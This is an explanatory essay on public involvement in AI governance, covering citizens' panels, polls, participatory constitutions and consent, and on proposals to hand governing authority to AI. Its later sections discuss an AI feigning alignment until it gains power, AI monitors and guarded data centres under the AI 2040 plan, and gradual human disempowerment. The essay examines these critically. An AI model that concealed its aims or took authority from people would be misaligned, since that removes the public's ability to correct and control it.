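| Level | Arnstein's rungs | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Informing | The office tells tenants that an agent handles claims |
| Consulting | Consultation, placation | Tenants comment or advise on the penalty for late forms, and the office decides |
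| Sharing power | Partnership | The office and a tenants' panel have to agree on the penalty |
| Deciding | Delegated power, citizen control | Tenants hold most seats on a board that can change the penalty or switch the agent off |

Most public involvement in AI takes place on the first two levels, informing and consulting. Chatbot notices and algorithm registers inform people. The EU's expert group consulted the public when it invited comments on its 2019 guidelines. The confidential talks behind the Dumfries House Principles gave the public no such chance to comment. Arnstein accepted that informing and consulting can be legitimate first steps, but she called consultation a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offer nothing more.

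Her ladder measures how much power participants have, not whether they represent anyone else. Ten tenants with full control over the penalty would be on the top rung even if thousands of other claimants had never heard of them.

### Writing a chatbot's rules by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations used the answers to train a model.

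A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because an earlier pilot that included such people had produced poor data.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation to participants as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.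 For instance, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

To choose among the 275, the researchers first used software to sort participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. They then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Statements that scored about 0.723 or more went into the constitution, the list of principles used in training. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The larger group had about 65% of the participants, so about 79% of everyone agrees, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 and the statement fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes.

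This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to majority rule, because a majority alone could not pass a rule that the smaller group widely opposed. But the method protects only minorities that are large enough and vote similarly enough for the software to find them. If 5% of each group were blind users who all opposed a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily.

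The researchers rewrote each successful statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a chatbot with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model compares pairs of responses against such instructions and the developer trains the chatbot to prefer the better ones. They also trained a second chatbot that differed only in using Anthropic's own constitution.

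About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

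These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, so it's unclear whether participants got the model they voted for. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle. Participants also never said which principle should take priority when two conflict, which left that choice to the model.

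This research had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights from the research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The current text, *Claude's constitution*, describes Anthropic's own intentions and is the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The public therefore came close to sharing power over one experimental model but was only consulted about the models that people use.

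### OpenAI's survey of model behaviour

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons. They did this without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the responses. It then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

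People agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret, partly because random choices would have matched people's rankings about half the time if OpenAI compared responses two at a time. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which may have affected how it read the Spec.

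The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read people's rankings and reasons and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether the reasons supported those changes. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the reasons of a million people.

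OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company never asked participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. By Arnstein's standard this was consultation, though more open than most, because OpenAI published the participants' answers and acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not be legitimate enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, but they can't do that while the company can reject every result.

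Arnstein described another weakness in such surveys. Poor mothers in American cities kept telling researchers that they wanted playgrounds for small children, but most didn't know what else they could ask for. They might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option. Similarly, people who rank four chatbot responses can't use their rankings to say that a company should delay a model or keep it out of schools.

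### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel can consider broader questions. Organisers choose members at random, usually so that the group resembles the population, and give them time to question experts and discuss the subject before they make recommendations.

A recent European Citizens' Panel on democratic resilience touched on AI, though AI was not its main subject. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* announced the end of the panel, which had met in three sessions. According to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), about 150 EU citizens took part over three months, finishing on 21 November. The Commission normally recruits such panels at random from all member states and reserves a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. Members considered how to strengthen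 democracy and discussed political accountability, technology, education, social cohesion and preparation for crises.

They gave their 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work, but it does not have to adopt any of them. Two weeks later, nobody knows whether they will change anything. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes plans for a smaller assembly with a similar status, in which about 65 Brussels residents would advise the regional government on responsible digital technology.

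Taiwan is a clearer case of influence. In March 2024, scammers there were using AI-generated videos of celebrities in online adverts. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They discussed the problem online in groups of about ten. They wanted platforms to verify who was behind each advert and to pay for losses if they didn't. Parliament passed a law with similar provisions that July. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) includes an interview with Tang about her views on citizens' assemblies.

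Taiwan's politicians kept the final decision, just as the Commission has, so the two exercises gave the public about the same formal power. Taiwan's had more influence, probably because the question was narrow and the government was ready to legislate. A group advising on whether to slow down frontier AI would have neither advantage. Landemore wants a global assembly to take on that question, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Neither proposal has the backing of a body that could make companies obey the result.

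### Two reasons to involve people

One reason to involve the public is that it leads to better decisions. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who thought poor residents needed shopping lessons because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their wage cheques. The planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Tenants could similarly tell the benefits office that hospitals often take three weeks to send a letter, which testing on old claims would not reveal.

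The other reason is that people are owed a say in decisions that govern them, whatever the outcome. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that AI ethics has concentrated too much on outcomes and should also give weight to procedures, people's participation in them, and a variety of values.

Suppose an AI model could predict perfectly what a panel of tenants would recommend after a weekend of discussion. The office could adopt the prediction without inviting anyone. If participation matters only because it improves decisions, this would save a weekend and lose nothing. On Tasioulas's view, the tenants would still lose something, because they would be living under a rule they had no part in making. OpenAI's automated method is a modest step towards that situation.

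The two reasons also lead to different choices about whom to invite. An office that wants better decisions should look for tenants who have been in hospital or can't read the form, while one that thinks everyone is owed a say should give every tenant an equal chance of a place. Huang and colleagues turned away people who knew nothing about AI. They could defend this by saying it improved the data, but it is harder to justify if those people are owed a say because they will live with AI too.

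### Can ordinary people judge, and will anyone listen?

There is good evidence that people's judgements change when they have time and information, which matters because the usual objection to public involvement is that most people know too little about AI to help govern it. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. The voters read balanced briefings and questioned experts from both sides. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, while a control group changed much less. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return legally fell by about half, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell by about two-thirds.

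That experiment did not cover AI, and a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. But the changes went against each party's usual position, so participants probably weren't just repeating what their side believed. People also don't need to understand how a model works to judge a question of values, such as whether a hospital stay excuses a late form.

However, whoever supplies a panel's information can steer the result. A company that writes the briefing, picks the experts and frames the question may get the answer it wants even from a randomly selected panel. AI adds a new version of this risk. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot changed many people's views. A panel that asked a company's chatbot about regulating that company would be exposed to the same influence. Organisers can reduce the risk by letting opponents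 of a proposal choose some of the experts and by publishing everything that members read.

The hardest problem to solve is "participation-washing" (Mona Sloane and colleagues, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, 2020), in which an organisation gains the appearance of public support without giving up any power. Good deliberation doesn't prevent this. In 2019, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 French citizens on climate change "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them.

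Ireland shows a better way to connect a panel to a decision. In 2017, 64% of the members of its Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. This gave politicians a proposal that ordinary people had examined. Parliament held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

Before asking tenants about the agent, the benefits office could publish a list of what it is prepared to change and promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. If it isn't prepared to change anything, it should tell tenants that it is only informing them.

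### What people say in surveys

Far more people have answered surveys about AI than have joined a panel on it. In the United States the results are consistent. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In a poll the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded widespread concern about human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, including those by Pew and Ipsos in this table:

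| Poll of US adults in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September | National poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
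| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Roser included only surveys that reached people through random phone numbers or randomly recruited panels, and left out polls that anyone can sign up for. In one such sign-up poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but the figure was 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

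In all five surveys, more people held a negative view than a positive one, but the wording still mattered because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in February, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, even though 16% chose Pew's extra option, "not sure". That option seems to have drawn people mainly from answers other than "too quickly".

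Quinnipiac's 73% figure combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, so it doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Poll questions that mention a trade-off are more informative than those that don't. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is easy to agree with, because the question didn't specify which humans would have control or what people would have to give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent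 safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", though the question didn't say how much slower development would be. Of the options that Quinnipiac offered, more people chose slowing powerful AI down (47%) than halting it until somebody can evaluate its safety (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

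Attitudes to AI differ between the United States and much of the world. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, *Global Attitudes on AI*, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern from Gallup, with people in wealthy countries with many daily users tending to fear more for the future. Ipsos's methods make countries harder to compare. It usually relies on online panels, and it warns that in countries such as India and Brazil these are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. It also often asks people to agree or disagree with a statement. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* quotes an earlier one put to Americans, "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Some people tend to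 agree with whatever statement they hear, and this tendency varies between cultures.

Even so, regional differences make it hard to claim humanity's consent. If most people in one region want to go faster and most in another want to slow down, a policy based on the world average would satisfy neither.

### Four kinds of evidence about consent

To consent to something, a person has to know roughly what it is, have a real chance to refuse, and agree. Polls, purchases, elections and citizens' panels each provide some evidence of consent, but none shows that all three conditions are met.

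A good poll includes people who would never attend a meeting, so it is the best guide to what a whole population thinks now. But answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to anything, and respondents may not have thought about the subject beforehand. The 64% in AP-NORC's poll gave legislators a strong reason to propose a law to slow development, but they did not authorise any particular law. Likewise, if 64% had said the pace was about right, that would not have authorised a company to build superintelligence.

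People choose to use AI products, so AI companies can fairly cite their customers as evidence that people find AI useful, but this doesn't show that people approve of where AI is going. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in four American adults use chatbots daily, but that more adults expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that even among heavy users surveyed in February and March, 34% had a negative view of AI and 23% a positive one. It can be rational to use AI and still view it negatively. A student, for example, may use a chatbot because her classmates do, although she would prefer that none of them did. Purchases also don't reflect the views of people affected by AI they didn't choose, such as the tenant whose claim was refused by an agent.

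Elections give the winners the right to make law, an authority that polls and purchases lack. But each voter has one vote to cover taxes, schools, war and AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so neither party's victory would show that voters wanted faster development. 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI. A government that wins an election has the right to introduce an AI agent in benefits offices, but it can't honestly claim that voters chose the agent unless it campaigned on introducing it.

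A citizens' panel comes closest to informed agreement, because its members have studied a specific proposal and heard the case against it. But almost nobody takes part. The European panel had about one member for every three million people in the EU, and the other residents didn't choose those members or hear what they heard. A small panel is also imprecise. If 60% of 150 randomly chosen people support a proposal, the share of the whole population that would support it after the same discussions could plausibly be between 52% and 68%. That margin would matter a great deal if the decision were irreversible.

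Campaigners who want "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence therefore have to specify which kind of evidence they mean. For a serious decision, these kinds of evidence work best together. A panel could examine the options and publish its reasons, the electorate or its representatives could decide, and regular polls could show whether people still accept the result after living with it. Even if voters approved the benefits agent by two to one, a tenant whose claim it had wrongly refused would still need to be able to appeal.

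## Should people ever hand control to AI?

A government could also ask voters to approve an AI with much more power than a benefits agent, one that could decide how much the country spends on rent support, who pays for it, and whether parliament may overrule its decisions. That would be a handover, a deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI. AI researchers had discussed the idea for years before it caused a public row between leading AI companies in November 2026.

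### Handover, automation and succession

Automating a task leaves authority with the people who already had it. The benefits agent may decide 10,000 claims a year, but a legislature writes the rules it applies, a tribunal can overturn its refusals, and the head of the office can switch it off. After a handover, the AI would have final authority over at least some of these decisions. The difference doesn't depend on how much work the AI does. An AI that drove every car in the country would still be doing a task if people set the traffic laws and could take back control, whereas one that could veto any order to launch nuclear weapons would be governing, even if it used the veto once in fifty years.

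Handover also differs from successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity as ruler of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims that people want it to pursue. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular in Silicon Valley, drew this distinction in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). Parekh (2026) summarises the essay in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible, and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

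Successionism has open defenders. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. Elon Musk has used the same metaphor, describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". Someone can want AI to govern for humanity's benefit without accepting successionism.

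Nobody knows how common handoverism is. According to Parekh, Teslo's own estimate is that 30% to 40% of AI safety specialists outside the companies accept it in some form, and that it is even more common among people with central jobs at the companies. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the estimate, and it groups together people with very different attitudes. One AI developer told her that rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed.

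### The case for handover

Alexander treats government as a service, to be judged by how well it meets people's need for protection from violence, fair courts and help in disasters. On this view, if an AI were known to be aligned and could meet these needs better than any politician, people who cared about their own interests would have a good reason to choose it.

Human government has its own dangers. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander points out that even if researchers solved alignment, "misaligned humans" could still start a nuclear war, stage a coup or cheat on a treaty. An AI with final say over the weapons could stop them.

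A handover could be large or small. Parekh lists Alexander's five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. In the "God" version, which has no such limit, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo believes Alexander favours this version, though she isn't certain she has understood him correctly.

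The argument for handing control to AI depends on four premises: that government is valuable for its results, that an AI could achieve better ones, that people could know the AI was aligned before giving it power, and that it would be worse for people to keep control.

### Testing the premises

Governing is partly a service, but it also means choosing between people who want different things. A patient and her dentist agree on what healthy teeth are, but tenants and taxpayers disagree about whether the benefits office should forgive late forms, and both sides may have their facts right. If an AI asked people what they wanted and followed the answer, people would still be governing on that question.

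Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could replace this kind of politics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a government run by AI would still be full of people, and citizens would still need ways to hold it accountable.

It is easier to accept that an AI could achieve better results. In the lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered, Dean Ball of OpenAI said researchers largely agree that AI will become better suited than people to run companies and governments. But greater ability makes alignment more important, because a very capable ruler with the wrong aims can do more harm than an incompetent one.

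The claim that people could know an AI was aligned is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose testers watch an AI make n decisions and find no betrayal. If p is the chance of a betrayal in any one decision, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After a million clean decisions, the testers could be 95% confident that p was below three in a million. An AI governing a large country might make ten million decisions a day, so this record would still be consistent with up to 30 betrayals a day.

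Even that result depends on the AI behaving the same way in power as it did in the tests. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it gained power, so its record could look exactly like an aligned AI's. Researchers can't test for this by putting an AI in charge of the world and taking back control if it fails. METR has found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment in today's models, and a handover would require much stronger evidence about much more capable ones. Researchers would have to learn an AI's aims from its internal workings, or design a new kind of AI whose aims they could prove.

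### The handover in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is the most concrete attempt to address this difficulty. The group, best known for the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents it mainly as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

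Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a co-author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* and says the opinions there are his own. Under the plan, each country puts its AI chips in data centres that the other can inspect. The forecasters expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous.

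In the mid-2030s, the companies stop making their AIs more capable once they are about as capable as the most brilliant people. Nobody trusts these AIs yet. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned AIs to study how they behave. Under these controls, the AIs do an enormous amount of alignment research. Ideally, this research replaces today's methods with a more mathematical way of building AIs, which lets people prove that an AI is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction.

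Once people are "very certain" of the result, perhaps around 2040, they hand AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". Presidents still make everyday decisions. But an AI controls the missiles, and it refuses if someone stages a coup and orders a nuclear strike for no reason.

This is a far smaller handover than the "God" version, and its precautions are much stricter than anything companies do now. But a proof would hold only for the definition of alignment researchers had written down, and people disagree about what an AI should want. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals do so. The AIs would then settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". That would fail a basic test of accountability, because no court or parliament could question a bargain it couldn't understand.

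The division into layers is also less stable than it looks, because an AI that blocks coups has to decide what counts as a coup. For decades, Turkey's army presented itself as the guardian of the republic, and it forced elected governments from office in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. If parliament voted to take back the missiles and the AI judged the vote to be a coup, the people running the policy layer could not overrule it. Alexander answers that a fully aligned AI would leave policy to people, but their authority would then depend on the AI's good character.

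### Self-determination and consent

Teslo objects to handing control to AI even if the handover goes well. She asks how most of humanity would consent to it, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards or how people would remain useful to one another. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent.

A worldwide vote to hand control to AI would only partly answer the question of consent, because it would also bind children and everyone born later. Ordinary laws do that too, but later generations can repeal them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's freedom doesn't include selling himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A permanent handover would be similar, except that the voters would be giving up other people's freedom as well as their own.

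Nations already bind their descendants through constitutions and treaties, which a supporter of handing control to AI might cite as a precedent. People can usually amend a constitution or leave a treaty, so the precedent supports only a handover that people could reverse.

In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture he published as an essay on 18 November, Ball (2026) argues against the sense that handing control to AI is unavoidable. He notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. According to the Crimson, he argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how fast AI would displace people. If they had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment. He thinks the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future" and wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

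Ball's evidence shows that society has so far adapted more slowly than some expected, but not that people will stay in charge once AI can do nearly everything better. He acknowledged this risk, saying that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window". His confidence therefore depends on a forecast about competition, and a committed democrat might want a reason for people to keep control even if that forecast is wrong.

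### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers such a reason in *Republicanism* (1997), which defends an old idea of freedom as non-domination. Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if he never interferes with her choices, because she does as she likes only with his permission and always has a reason to keep him happy. On a more familiar view, she would be free because nobody interferes with her choices.

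Under the "God" version of handover, everyone would be in the tenant's position. She might get a better home than any human government had given her, but she couldn't insist on it, challenge the decision or vote out whoever made it.

Whether Pettit's argument covers a *provably* aligned AI depends on how he defines domination. In 1997 he held that power dominates people if nothing forces its holder to take account of their interests and opinions. A handoverist could say that the proof forces the AI to do so, which would make it more like a constitution than a master. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), however, Pettit emphasised control, arguing that a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in directing it. A proof of good intentions gives them no such share. The later version fits the tenant's situation better, because people change their minds about what they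 want and need a way to put the change into effect.

Critics think Pettit's standard of freedom is too demanding. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody could ever meet it, because enough citizens could always band together to dominate anyone else. One answer is that domination comes in degrees. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and they may refuse. An AI that controlled weapons and factories directly would need nobody's cooperation, so its subjects would be much more dominated than citizens of an ordinary democracy.

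The argument also applies to human rulers. *AI 2040* warns that if companies align their AIs, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligences. If the realistic choice were between that group and an AI aligned with everyone, Pettit's principle would count against both, and Alexander's case would look much stronger.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Handing over too early could be a permanent mistake, but waiting has risks too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best available AI is aligned. If people wait ten years, they may learn enough to be more confident, but each year under human control carries some chance of a catastrophe such as nuclear war. Let h be that yearly chance, and q the chance that the AI is aligned after ten years. The chance of a good outcome from waiting and then handing over is

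(1 − h)¹⁰ × q

| Yearly risk under human control | Chance the AI is aligned after ten years | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 97.0% |
| 0.2% | 91% | 89.2% |
| 1% | 99% | 89.5% |

Waiting offers a better chance than the 90% from an immediate handover only in the first row, where people learn a lot and the risk in the meantime is low. The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides would need to estimate. They also leave out the value of self-determination, so someone who cares about it would wait in some cases where an immediate handover has the better odds.

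Alexander's best argument against keeping control forever rests on a similar calculation. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe for 500 years is about 37%. But if better treaties and technology halved the risk every 50 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe indefinitely would be about 82%. People could use AI to help reduce the risk without giving AI control.

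A reversible handover would avoid much of the problem, but it is hard to design. People need to be able to take power back to correct a mistake, but if they can do so instantly, a coup leader can too, and the AI can't protect anyone from him. Pettit describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. The friend can refuse him the key tonight without becoming his master. A nation could similarly require two referendums a year apart before the AI gave up its powers. A coup leader would struggle to meet that condition, but the arrangement would work only if the AI obeyed the result.

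### The exchange of November 2026

In the report that started the November row, Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions and wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

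Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. Besides wanting to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, Amodei had said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. He expected AI systems to lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In a 2024 essay he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps using a judgement derived from human values.

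Besides rejecting the phrase "surrender human free will", Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, Castro reports. Taken literally, this rules out even the limited handover in *AI 2040*, which gives up some self-determination for the sake of security. He said that automation might have to slow or stop if it threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building its successors without adequate human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control without substantially changing what they built.

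Some critics weren't satisfied. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh names one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview.

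On the other side, Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matches Amodei's public record. He traces the slide to 2023 and doubts it had full corporate approval. He also reports that Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus.

Mills reported what some employees think, while Amodei denied holding the view himself, so both can be accurate. Most of Amodei's earlier remarks concern tasks, such as running a laboratory. The economy he imagined is harder to count as a task, since deciding who gets what is among the main things governments do. He described it as a possibility and didn't recommend it, so it is weak evidence that he favours handover. But it shows that his distinction between governing and completing tasks needs to be clearer.

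His rivals' statements leave the same boundary unclear. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In these remarks, neither man says which decisions his own company's agents should never make.

### Is there a better plan?

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He complains that most AI leaders know people don't want a handover, yet offer only pleasant phrases about democracy and hope somebody else will work out the rest.

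Competition is the main reason to fear that human control would be unstable. Suppose two companies own equally capable AIs. The first company's directors take a week to approve each major decision, while the second lets its AI decide within a minute. If the AI's decisions are at least as good, the second company will win customers and the first will have to copy it or shrink. Armies face the same pressure. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who says that organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

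The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a way to stay in control. People would use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems would keep far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from becoming dangerous. Barak accepts that this won't happen on the present course. Mowshowitz replies that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. (OpenAI's proposed limits on capability are one attempt.)

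Parekh suggested a different approach in the final part of his series, published before Mowshowitz's challenge. He wants billions of AIs to work for billions of people, with no single AI, company or capital in charge. That would prevent rule by one machine, but people would still compete, and a person who insisted on checking her agent's work could lose out to a neighbour who didn't.

An agreement not to build superintelligence may be unstable too. Alexander notes that arms control agreements often fail. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. As chips and methods improve, dangerous AI will need less equipment, so cheating will become harder to detect.

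Mowshowitz has shown that nobody has a complete plan for keeping control, but nobody has one for handing it over either. *AI 2040* relies on people controlling highly capable AIs for years, under a treaty that rivals obey, before transferring any power. If governments could do that, they would already have achieved much of what opponents of handover want. They could then use the remaining time to look for a lasting way to keep control, as well as for proof that giving it up would be safe.

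### Losing control without a decision

People could refuse every handover of control to AI and still lose it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI seeks power and nobody votes to give it any.

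People could lose influence over their government if it came to depend less on their taxes. Suppose a government raises 70% of its revenue from workers and 30% from AI companies. A strike that halved the workers' payments would cost it 35% of its revenue, so ministers have to listen. If workers later supply only 20%, the same strike would cost it 10%. Workers would keep the right to vote and strike, but ministers would have less to fear from ignoring them. Some states that live on oil revenue can already neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

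When people lose control in one area, they can lose it faster in others. AI companies that earn most of a country's income can pay for lobbying, and the laws they obtain may help them replace more workers. If people also get most of their news and advice from those companies' products, they may find it harder to recognise the change or organise against it.

An optimist could reply that aligned AIs would warn people and help them organise, and that citizens would still own shares and elect governments. This is a serious reply, because people need not be powerless when the process starts. But an AI that faithfully serves one company will help it compete, and competition drives the process. Legal ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it, and by then those institutions may also depend on AI.

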